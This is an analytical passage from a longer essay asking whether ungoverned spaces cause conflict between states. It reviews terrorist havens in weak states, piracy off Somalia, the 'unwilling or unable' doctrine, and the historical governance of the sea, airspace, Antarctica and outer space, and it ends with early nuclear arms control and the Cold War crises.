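The relationship between weak governance and instability is probably not linear. *Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* (2024) found that more territorial control helps to end terrorist groups only up to a threshold. Because terrorism also weakens states, the study used the combination of natural disasters and ethnic divisions to isolate changes in state failure that terrorists had not caused. This method works only if disasters affect terrorist groups through state failure alone. That is a strong assumption, because disasters can also bring in aid money for groups to steal or create grievances that help them recruit.

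The research on groups is more compatible with the critics' view than it seems. Suppose 5 of 50 weak states each host one group that makes ten attacks a year, while 20 of 100 stronger states each host one that makes four. The groups in weak states are two and a half times as active, but 90 percent of weak states host no group, and the stronger states account for more attacks in total, 80 against 50. A study of groups measures how dangerous a group is once it exists in a weak state, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous weak states are in general.

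Stewart Patrick, a foreign-policy scholar, examined this question in *Weak Links* (2011). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt* from the book describes an index that ranks 141 developing countries on twenty indicators of state performance. Patrick combined the rankings with case studies of terrorism, weapons proliferation, crime, energy and disease, and concluded that most fragile states threaten mainly their own people and that a regime's unwillingness to act often matters more than its inability. Oppenheim (2014) went further in *When States Fall Apart*, a study of terrorism and epidemics, finding that broken institutions often make failed states less likely than stronger ones to spread such dangers.

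The evidence on terrorist groups makes it hard to deny any causal connection, as some critics do in work such as *The Myth of the Failed State and the War on Terror*. The more defensible criticism is that a country's politics largely determine whether such groups exist there, while state weakness makes some existing groups more durable and active. All these studies measure terrorism, and none tests the causal claim that weak states make war or arms racing between other states more likely.

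### Weak states that work, and rulers who are not states

*The link between 'ungoverned spaces' and terrorism*, a briefing paper from August 2014, notes that RAND's point that terrorists need infrastructure applies especially to those who attack abroad, who also need routes to international airports. Patrick (2006), in *Weak States and Global Threats*, similarly considered Pakistan and Kenya better bases than Somalia or Liberia because they had banks, telephones, flights and officials who would take bribes. Simons and Tucker add that in a country without any order, terrorists must spend scarce resources on guarding themselves or pay someone else to do it, and that local quarrels soon draw them in.

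Most "ungoverned" areas have rulers of some kind. *'Ungoverned Spaces'?*, an essay by the anthropologist Magnus Marsden published by Hurst, describes the Afghanistan-Pakistan borderland as a place where warlords, religious militants, tribal chiefs and state-backed militias hold overlapping power. Patrick prefers the term "alternatively governed". If this is correct, victims abroad often have someone to pressure or bargain with, but they may be reluctant to try because negotiating with a warlord grants him some legitimacy and weakens the official government.

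Arsenault and Bacon agree that few places are genuinely ungoverned, but they still think physical havens matter. People who train together build trust that is hard to build online, and leaders in a secure place can better control their members and money. At least 39 of the 58 groups then on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations had a haven.

They also fault the critics for a failed prediction. Patrick wrote in 2006 that the poor suburbs of Paris were as likely to serve as havens as the Sahara or the slums of Karachi, yet by 2014 havens had grown in Karachi and the Sahara. Patrick's 2010 article also cited the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as a weakly governed region where al-Qaeda had failed to take hold, but jihadist groups seized northern Mali two years later. A poorly governed region can therefore look harmless for years and then quickly become dangerous, so its present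 calm does not prove that it is safe.

### Willing hosts and helpless hosts

Because the label "ungoverned" mixes different problems, Arsenault and Bacon classify terrorist havens by whether the host government wants to remove the group and whether it has the specific means to do so. They assess each group separately, since one government may shelter some terrorists and fight others. Pakistan in 2014 had havens of every kind.

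| Host government's attitude | It lacks the means to remove the group | It has the means to remove the group |
|---|---|---|
| Supports or tolerates the group | Government-enabled haven: Lashkar-e-Taiba | Government-sponsored haven: Afghan Taliban, Haqqani Network |
| Opposes the group | Contested haven: Pakistani Taliban, al-Qaeda in the tribal areas | No lasting haven |

Lashkar-e-Taiba, which attacked Mumbai in 2008, had its 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, in the part of Pakistan where the state works best, and the army valued it as a weapon against India. Arsenault and Bacon nevertheless judged that the army could no longer remove it easily. The group ran schools, ambulances and blood banks. It recruited from the same Punjabi districts as the army, and some of its members were former officers, so an assault might have split the army. Removing the group would have required police,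 prosecutors and courts, all of which were weak.

The Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani Network, an allied Afghan insurgent group, were easier to remove because they were foreigners whose war was across the border, but Pakistan's army kept them to influence Afghanistan and limit India's role there. By contrast, al-Qaeda won over local power-brokers in the tribal areas, while the Pakistani Taliban challenged the tribal leaders and sometimes replaced them.

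The distinction affects what outsiders can usefully do. Training and equipment may help a government that opposes a group, but they are wasted on a sponsor, which needs a reason to change its policy. Arsenault and Bacon credit long international pressure with helping to change the policies of Libya and Sudan. Where a government supports a group and is also weak, they would make aid conditional on evidence that it intends to act against the group, such as prosecutions.

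The typology depends on judging intentions, which governments have reason to disguise. A state that tolerates terrorists can avoid blame by claiming it lacks the means to stop them. Observers may also infer unwillingness merely because a haven survives, which would make the theory impossible to refute. Still, the typology explains the Afghan case better than "ungoverned" does, and it shows why more state power is not always a remedy. Even a sponsor's protection has limits. *A blessing or a curse?*, a statistical study of state support, found that a haven provided by a sponsor raises the risk that the target state will destroy the group by force. The study's explanation is that sponsors may pass on information about the groups they host to avoid military operations on their own soil.

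### Piracy off Somalia

Somalia proved a poor base for al-Qaeda in the 1990s, but in the late 2000s gangs on its coast began seizing merchant ships for ransom on the route between the Suez Canal and the Indian Ocean. The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that collects reports from ships, attributed 111 attacks to Somali pirates in 2008, nearly 220 in each of the next two years and 237 in 2011. The number fell to 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013.

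Piracy is better evidence than terrorism for the first step of the argument, that actors in an ungoverned domain can harm outsiders. Of the crimes in Patrick's book, piracy is one of the more clearly connected to weak states, while money laundering, for example, has no obvious connection. Somali gangs had to anchor captured ships near the shore for weeks or months while they bargained, which an effective coastguard would have prevented. Even so, they worked mainly from Puntland and central Somalia, where clans and local authorities kept enough order for the business to run, and less from Mogadishu, where the fighting was heavy.

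States harmed by Somali piracy cooperated, whereas the argument predicts that injured states will act alone and come into conflict. In June 2008 the UN Security Council allowed foreign navies to pursue pirates into Somali waters with the consent of the country's transitional government. The European Union, NATO and an American-led coalition sent warships, and China, Russia, India and Japan did so separately. Officers from many of these forces met regularly in Bahrain to exchange information and coordinate patrols. Shipping companies also put barbed wire and armed guards on their vessels. Attacks collapsed while the Somali state was still very weak, so outsiders suppressed most of the harm without first establishing effective government on land. The danger remained, however, and pirates again hijacked a large cargo ship in December 2023.

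Rivals could cooperate because the pirates threatened everyone's trade and had no government behind them. Yemen's Houthi movement has also attacked ships nearby, but it governs a large part of Yemen, a very weak state, and receives weapons from Iran. Just Security recounts that the attacks began in 2023 in the Red Sea, through which about 12 percent of international trade passes, and that the United States bombed Houthi positions in 2025. China and Russia did not join the American-led operations. Weak government helped both the pirates and the Houthis operate, but only the Houthi attacks became part of a contest between states.

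### Force against "unwilling or unable" states

Governments have developed a legal argument for acting alone. The United Nations Charter forbids force against another state's territory except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, though a state may also consent to foreign forces on its soil. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine extends self-defence to cover attacks by armed groups. If a group attacks state A from state B's territory, and B will not or cannot stop it, the doctrine would let A strike the group there without B's consent.

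*Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) lists cases in which governments relied on this reasoning, openly or by implication. South Africa used it for action against fighters in Zambia in 1980, Israel for attacks on Palestinian fighters in Lebanon in 1981, and the United States for the raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Turkey stated the grievance most clearly in 1996, when it told the UN that it could not "stand idle" while a terrorist group exploited Iraq's loss of control over its north.

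The doctrine remains controversial, partly because the state that wants to use force usually decides for itself whether the host has failed. Writers on the subject suggest considering the host's past efforts, its resources and any pattern of attacks, but these factors still leave much to judgement. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, an "unwilling" government supports or tolerates the group, while an "unable" one may be fighting it and could lose authority when foreign aircraft join in. Terranova would drop "unable" from the test, fearing that keeping it would expose the poorest countries to intervention whenever armed groups adopt weapons, including AI, that those countries cannot counter. Dropping it would protect sovereignty, but an attacked state would then depend on the host's consent or on a Security Council that may be deadlocked.

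These cases show that injured states sometimes resort to force, which is the third step of the argument. India, however, did not use force after the Mumbai attack in 2008. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days. Pakistan denied involvement in the killings. This is the kind of crisis the causal claim predicts, and it was more serious than anything piracy produced. But the dispute over Kashmir is decades older than Lashkar-e-Taiba, and India accused Pakistan of sponsoring terrorists, not of failing to govern its territory.

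Interventions have also created or worsened the conditions they were meant to fix. The American-led invasion of 2003 turned Iraq from a brutal but functioning state into one that attracted jihadists, as Patrick noted in 2006, citing the director of the CIA. American missile strikes on Afghanistan in 1998 raised bin Laden's standing, according to Arsenault and Bacon, and did not persuade the Taliban to expel al-Qaeda. In Somalia in 2006, warlords reportedly backed by the United States fought the Islamic Courts Union, a movement that offered policing and settled disputes. Many Somalis hated the warlords, so the campaign made the Courts more credible, and al-Shabaab emerged from the movement. After NATO helped overthrow Libya's government in 2011, fighters and weapons from Libya strengthened the rebellion in Mali.

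Peaceful efforts to extend state control can do harm too. Beehner, a researcher at the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, argues that state-building may push armed groups over the border into weaker states. Violence then shifts from one country to its neighbour, and a civil conflict may become an international one.

The argument holds that poor governance *leads* to intervention, so the resulting violence cannot be blamed on the interventions alone. How much the territory contributed depends on whether the intervention responded to harm that came from it. The 2001 war in Afghanistan did, although the government there was a willing host rather than an absent one. The invasion of Iraq did not, since Iraq had a strong government and the invasion itself produced the disorder. No reliable method divides the violence between poor governance and intervention, but in these cases weak territories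 by themselves mostly endangered their own people and their neighbours. Larger wars and crises came when outside governments used force, often because of older rivalries or other aims as well as the lack of a working government.

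## What did states do about the sea, the air, Antarctica and outer space?

Somalia and Afghanistan each had a government, at least on paper, so other states could argue over whether it was unwilling or unable to act. Nobody had a generally recognised right to govern the open sea, the sky before the First World War, Antarctica or outer space. These places are a better test of whether missing rules cause trouble between states, because the quarrels over them were mostly about what the rules should be.

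### The sea

For centuries, governments disagreed about which ships and cargoes they could seize in wartime. *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)* (Yeneroğlu and Budak, 2024) describes two incompatible practices. Britain took enemy goods even from neutral ships, while France let such goods pass but seized neutral goods from enemy ships. Privateers, who lived on what they captured, made these disputes worse. British privateers had brought in 153 French vessels and 35 neutral ones before Britain announced in 1758 that neutrals must not take over French colonial trade in wartime. That year they brought in 128 French vessels and 130 neutral ones.

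Seven European powers abolished privateering on 16 April 1856, in a declaration at the end of the Crimean War. They also agreed not to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, except contraband (goods useful for war). The reason they gave was that uncertainty about the law could lead to "serious difficulties, and even conflicts" (ICRC, *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*), which closely fits the argument about ungoverned spaces.

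Britain also had a less public reason. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013) describes the declaration as a package deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutral traders and got rid of privateering in return. The main target was the United States, which had a weak navy but a huge merchant fleet that it could turn into privateers. Hattendorf (2015) writes in *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering* that most other countries had already largely forgotten privateering as a weapon. The American government offered to join only if navies also had to leave private shipping alone, and it never signed.

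The ban worked anyway, because privateers needed ports and the declaration closed most of the world's ports to them. The United States had last used privateers in the War of 1812, though the naval historian Michael Crawford notes that it kept the right to use them until the Kennedy administration. States continued to quarrel over neutral trade after privateering ended. In the First World War, Britain lengthened its list of contraband until it covered almost everything, and German submarines sank neutral ships, which helped bring the United States into the war.

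In peacetime, the main question was how far from the coast a state's authority reached. The usual limit was three miles. In 1886, the United States began seizing British seal-hunting ships well beyond that limit in the Bering Sea. Britain protested, and the two governments went to arbitration. In 1893, the arbitrators rejected the American claim but wrote rules to protect the seals, which settled a dispute over unilateral action without war. In 1930, a conference at The Hague tried and failed to set the width of territorial waters.

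On 28 September 1945, US President Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the continental shelf, about 750,000 square miles of shallow seabed off the American coast. His proclamation (Truman, 1945) left the water above it open to all shipping and promised to settle boundaries with neighbours by agreement. *Origins and Evolution of the Exclusive Economic Zone* recounts that American diplomats had consulted twelve governments beforehand and that few states protested. Chile and Peru went much further in 1947, claiming the sea itself out to 200 miles. The seabed drops steeply off the west coast of South America, so a claim limited to the shelf would have given them little. By the time a United Nations conference took up the question in 1973, 25 states still kept to three miles, 66 claimed twelve, 15 claimed between four and ten, and eight claimed 200.

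Iceland and Britain clashed over such claims. Iceland, which depended on fishing for 80 percent of its exports according to Time, extended its fishing limit to 4 miles in 1952, 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Guðmundsson (2006), in *The Cod and the Cold War*, describes what followed. The British fishing industry responded to the first extension with an embargo on Icelandic fish, and the government responded to the other three by sending the Royal Navy. Icelandic coastguard ships cut the wires of British trawlers' nets, and frigates and coastguard ships collided repeatedly. In 1973, a sailor died in an accident while repairing a damaged ship. Iceland later broke off diplomatic relations, the only such break between NATO members during the Cold War. The last dispute ended in 1976, when Britain accepted the 200-mile limit in exchange for limited and temporary fishing rights, according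 to CIMSEC's *The Cod Wars and Today*.

The Cod Wars are the best evidence from the sea for the claim that missing rules cause instability. Britain and Iceland had no older enmity, and the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson points out that they had institutional, economic and cultural ties that people expect to prevent such clashes. Without the uncertainty over fishing limits, they would have had little to fight about. But they did have a procedure for settling the issue, because Iceland had agreed in 1961 that either side could take a future dispute to the International Court of Justice. Iceland later denied that the court had jurisdiction, and it did not change its policy when the court ruled in Britain's favour in 1974.

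Their alliance also limited the violence. Icelandic ministers repeatedly threatened to leave NATO and expel American forces from their base at Keflavík, and British ministers decided in 1961 that the defence of the North Atlantic mattered more than trawler owners. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency*, such restraints probably would not hold back a larger state that wanted to overturn the existing order.

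The campaign for a general treaty on the sea began in 1967, when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, told the UN General Assembly that escalating tension would be "inevitable" without an international regime for the seabed. Earlier that year, the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a conference because they were concerned about access to straits. If states generally extended their territorial seas to twelve miles, more than 100 straits would fall inside national waters, where the two powers' submarines might have to surface and show a flag. United Nations (1998) describes the bargain that more than 160 states reached in 1982, after nine years of talks. Coastal states got a territorial sea of twelve miles and an exclusive economic zone of 200 miles, in which they control fish, oil and minerals. Naval powers kept free passage through straits. An international authority would manage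 the deep seabed, and members accepted a binding procedure for disputes. The economic zones cover 38 million square nautical miles, more than a third of the ocean, and contain about 87 percent of its known oil and gas.

Friction over fishing limits fell, but some disputes moved farther out to sea. In 1995, a Canadian ship fired warning shots and seized the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler fishing just beyond Canada's zone. The American senator Claiborne Pell, quoted by UNCLOS Debate, thought the two countries could have settled the dispute without shots if both had joined the Convention.

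China, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia have all ratified the Convention, but this has not settled their disputes in the South China Sea. The Convention has no rule for deciding who owns an island, and it may even have made ownership more valuable. A lone island that can support a population entitles its owner to an economic zone extending 200 nautical miles, which can cover about 126,000 square nautical miles. An uninhabitable rock brings only a 12-mile territorial sea, which covers about 450. In 2016, a tribunal under the Convention found that none of the Spratly Islands qualified for the larger zone and that China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the sea had no legal basis. China rejected the ruling. In August 2025, two Chinese government ships collided while chasing a Philippine coastguard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. However, the deadliest clashes in the South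 China Sea happened in 1974 and 1988, before the Convention entered into force in 1994.

### The air

German balloons, some with army officers on board, drifted into France several times in 1908, and it was unclear whether they had a right to be there. The French government called a conference in Paris in 1910. Delegates drafted most of a treaty but could not agree on whether a state that let its own aircraft fly over part of its territory also had to let foreign aircraft fly there. Britain, which was beginning to worry about attack from the air, wanted to keep the right to exclude foreign aircraft.

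During the First World War, neutral countries such as the Netherlands and Switzerland fired on aircraft that crossed their borders, and hardly anyone afterwards defended a general freedom to fly over other countries. States then recognised in the Paris Convention of 1919 that each had complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory. The United States never ratified the Convention but put the same principle into its own law in 1926.

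*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, recounts how internationalists between the wars hoped to put aviation under international control and create an international air force to keep the peace. The Economist called the case for this "overwhelming" because flying was supranational by nature. These plans failed, and only modest oversight of civil aviation survived. At the Chicago conference of 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed joint international ownership of the main long-distance airlines, but most other governments were not interested. The Chicago Convention kept national sovereignty and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization. States left most commercial routes to bargaining between pairs of governments.

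Sovereignty over airspace settled who could exclude whom, the question raised by the balloon flights, but it did not stop governments from trespassing. In 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Both governments knew the rule, and the United States had secretly broken it. In 1983, a Soviet fighter destroyed a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. States responded a year later by adding an explicit duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A clear border in the sky can therefore create a new danger, because a nervous air force may shoot to defend it.

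### Antarctica

Seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1940s. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the peninsula that reaches towards South America, and all three governments built huts there to strengthen their case. From 1949 they assured one another each year that they would send no warships south of latitude 60°S, except on customary voyages.

On 1 February 1952, British civilians landed at Hope Bay to re-establish a base. An Argentine party already there forced them back onto their ship. An official report catalogued by the University of Tasmania records shots fired over the landing party. The governor of the Falkland Islands cabled London that this "presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. Argentina immediately explained that its commander had acted in error. According to the government's account in Hansard (1952),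 the record of the British Parliament, the governor then visited the bay in a frigate, and the British rebuilt their base without further trouble. A year later, British marines landed on Deception Island, took two Argentine sailors prisoner and destroyed an Argentine base. A Chilean base nearby was also lost (WordDisk's *Deception Island incident*).

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Their scientists had just spent eighteen months working together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme. Under Article IV, states do not give up existing claims but may not make new ones, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Building a hut could no longer help a state win territory, so states had less reason to burn down each other's huts. The treaty also bans military bases, weapons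 tests and nuclear explosions. Observers from the states that take part in decisions under the treaty can enter any station at any time.

Nobody has fought over Antarctic territory since the treaty. The best evidence that the treaty helped comes from the Falklands War of 1982. Britain and Argentina fought over islands just north of the area the treaty covers, but they did not extend the war into Antarctica, and both remained members of the treaty. The comparison is imperfect, because the Falklands had inhabitants and Argentina cared far more about the islands than about Antarctica. Still, the war shows that the two governments were willing to fight over remote land in the south, so better relations between them cannot explain the peace in Antarctica.

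### Outer space

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 without asking permission from the many countries the satellite would pass over, and none of them protested. National airspace could not easily extend upwards without limit, because a satellite in a typical low orbit crosses dozens of countries every day. The American government welcomed the precedent because it planned to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit.

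Weapons were more troubling. On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Radiation trapped by the Earth's magnetic field damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1, which the United States had launched for its ally less than three months earlier. Britain did not retaliate. In 1963, the two countries and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in space, in a treaty that was part of wider efforts to control nuclear arms.

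The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. It bars states from claiming the Moon or any other part of space, putting nuclear weapons in orbit or building military bases on celestial bodies. It also makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. A later convention made governments liable for damage caused by their space objects, and Canada invoked it after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.

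According to Manning (2020), in *The governance conundrum*, the 1967 treaty has little on collisions, debris or interference with another country's satellites, and no mechanism for settling disputes. States have not defined what counts as an act of war in space, where an attacker can jam a satellite for an hour or destroy it. No binding rule forbids a state from blowing up its own satellites. China did so in 2007 and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia did so in 2021, and the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to take shelter.

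The United States promised in 2022 to stop destructive tests of this kind, and 155 states supported the idea in a UN vote that December. Russia and China voted against it. In 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for a missile defence with space-based interceptors. The 1967 treaty does not forbid these interceptors because they would carry no nuclear weapons.

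Debris has become a practical problem too. The European Space Agency estimated in 2025 that more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre were in orbit. That November, Chinese astronauts delayed their return to Earth because debris had apparently struck their spacecraft, and they came home in another. A month later, the American company SpaceX complained that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed within 200 metres of one of its own because nobody had shared the new satellite's position. China had complained to the UN in 2021 that its space station had twice had to dodge SpaceX satellites. In January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 satellites, partly to reduce the risk of collision, although no international rule required it to. None of these incidents has caused a crisis so far, but during a war scare a government might not believe that the loss of a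 military satellite was an accident.

### Division, joint rule and toleration

States have divided these domains among themselves, governed them jointly through common bans as well as shared institutions, and tolerated gaps in the rules.

| Matter | Outcome | What states had to give up | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal waters and seabed | Division | Much, for distant fishing fleets | Yes, coastal patrols can |
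| Airspace | Division | Little after 1918 | Usually |
| Privateering | Joint rule (ban) | Little, except for the United States | Yes, in port |
| Antarctica | Joint rule | Little | Yes, by inspection |
| Deep seabed | Joint rule | Little in 1982 | Usually, since mining ships are large |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Joint rule (ban) | Little | Not reliably |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Toleration | Much | Tests yes, capabilities often not |
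| Space debris | Toleration, with voluntary guidelines | A moderate amount, and rising | Yes, but the culprit may be unclear |

States are likely to divide a domain when it touches their territory and each can patrol its share. Each coastal state recognises its neighbours' maritime zones because it wants them to recognise its own, and it can catch foreign trawlers without international inspectors. Outer space was harder to divide because satellites cross every border, and Antarctica because at least one of the three rival claimants would have lost out.

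Low stakes help joint rule, and so does easy verification, and to some extent each can make up for the lack of the other. Suppose breaking an agreement would gain a state G, others have a chance d of noticing, and they could then make it pay a price P. Cheating is worthwhile if

G > d × P.

If P is 50 and G is 10, a detection chance (d) above 20 percent is enough to deter cheating. If G rises to 40, d has to exceed 80 percent. Nobody inspects satellites for nuclear weapons before launch, but G was small in 1967 because both superpowers had missiles on land and in submarines that did the same job more cheaply than weapons in orbit. Anti-satellite weapons are useful in war because modern armed forces depend on satellites. They are also hard to identify, because a missile interceptor or a repair satellite may also be able to destroy a satellite. G is therefore high and d is low, which largely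 explains why that gap remains.

Joint rule lasts longest when nobody has much to gain by leaving, and the deep seabed is now a test of what happens when that gain (G) rises. Seabed minerals were too expensive to mine in 1982, and the United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the authority that the other states had created.

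These histories partly support the narrower behavioural claim that rules arrive when powerful states expect to lose without them. Britain feared American privateers, and both superpowers feared losing passage through straits. The 200-mile zone fits the claim less well, because Chile, Peru and Iceland wanted it and the naval powers resisted. But its supporters waited 35 years for a treaty, and got it only in a bargain that protected foreign navies. Truman's claim is harder to explain this way, because a powerful state extended its authority mainly to get oil, and its attempt to fill a gap caused the scramble that followed.

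Rules may also have followed calm instead of causing it. Privateering had been declining for forty years when the European powers banned it. Britain and Argentina had defused the Hope Bay incident within weeks, seven years before the Antarctic Treaty, and no state had yet put a nuclear weapon into orbit when the superpowers promised not to. These treaties may still have prevented later trouble, as the one in Antarctica probably did, but the calm that followed is weak evidence of their effect. Even the fishing disputes had largely ended before the 1982 Convention. Britain accepted Iceland's limit in 1976, and within about a year the United States and the European Community had adopted 200-mile fishing limits of their own. The shared 200-mile rule probably did reduce friction, but states had begun to follow it before they signed the Convention.

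## What happened while nuclear, biological and cyber weapons had few rules?

A state may know very little about what a rival's weapons laboratories are building, so agreements on weapons depend heavily on verification, the means of checking that each party is keeping its word. Nuclear weapons had almost no international rules from 1945 to 1963. A complete ban on biological weapons has been in force since 1975, but nobody inspects for breaches. States have agreed on voluntary norms for cyberattacks but still argue about how older international law applies.

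### The failed plan to control the atom

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. The plan came from a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's main technical adviser. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines, control the plants that could make bomb material and license peaceful uses, as Summerscales recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026). The panel trusted ownership more than inspection. It left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

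On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan to the United Nations, insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss checks afterwards. Baruch's proposal required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. The Americans, however, would have had to disarm under Gromyko's proposal without knowing whether anyone else was secretly building bombs.

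The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", because the American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and had increasingly mistrusted each other since early 1945. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. American officials had already given up hope by mid-1946.

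The nuclear case weakens the claim that states act when they foresee the danger of an ungoverned domain, because they foresaw this danger unusually early. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944, a year before anyone had a working bomb, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. But the Soviet government wanted the bomb too much to stop trying to build one, and the American government would not give up its own on trust alone.

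The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s study from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, observes that the plan failed and the arms race followed. That order is right, but the race was already under way when the plan failed, because the Soviet bomb project had begun during the war and sped up after Hiroshima. The plan's failure therefore removed only a slim chance of stopping the race.

### The crises of 1948 to 1962

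The United States and the Soviet Union then went through several crises with no agreed limits on their weapons. In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, and President Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. American leaders discussed using the bomb during the Korean War of 1950–53 and again when China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954–55 and 1958. From 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to push Western troops out of Berlin, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border there.

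The most dangerous crisis came a year later, when the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer talked him out of it. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in exchange for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

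Most of these crises were about territory, and no treaty on nuclear weapons would have settled who controlled Berlin or Korea. The lack of rules is a much better explanation for the Cuban crisis, because that dispute was about the missiles themselves. No rule prohibited either superpower from putting missiles near the other, and neither had an agreed way to object before they arrived. But the Soviet Union also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and to make up for the American lead in long-range missiles, and it would have had these motives under almost any treaty that the United States was willing to sign.

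### Plans to stop China's bomb

In the early 1960s, American officials also considered a preventive attack on China, which was building its first nuclear weapon. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the discussions from declassified documents. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing raids and covert paramilitary operations, and American officials raised preventive action with senior Taiwanese visitors, according to the National Security Archive (2001). William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, mentioned an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that it is hard to see how anyone could have passed off a bombing deep inside China as an accident.

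In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest. According to the history magazine Origins, the Americans later asked the Soviet ambassador whether Moscow would accept US bombers destroying China's nuclear sites, but made no progress.

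A US State Department study argued against attacking China. Its author expected China to keep probing borders and supporting revolutionaries, because even long-range missiles would not change the basic imbalance between the two countries. The study concluded that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

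The episode partly supports the claim that a lack of rules creates instability. No rule barred China's program, so the United States could choose only between force, persuasion and acceptance. But it chose acceptance, because it expected its much larger arsenal to deter China. Later treaties have not removed the temptation to attack either. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, though both Iraq and Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors. Rules can give a state another way to complain, but they can also provide evidence to justify an attack. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first Israeli strikes.

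### The first treaties

The Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into cooperating. In June 1963, they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In August, they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both went on testing underground for decades.

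Kennedy had warned that year that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. Five states could keep their weapons for the time being, and the others promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian plants. In return, the others could expect help with nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate on disarmament. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme. Trager notes that scholars still disagree over whether sharing civilian technology tempted some states to build bombs. Summerscales lists India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, among the countries that put peaceful assistance to military use.

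The first American–Soviet limits came in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos without on-site visits. One agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. The launcher freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides put several on each missile. The world's stock of warheads rose from roughly 40,000 in 1972 to about 70,000 in 1986.

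### Treaties or deterrence?

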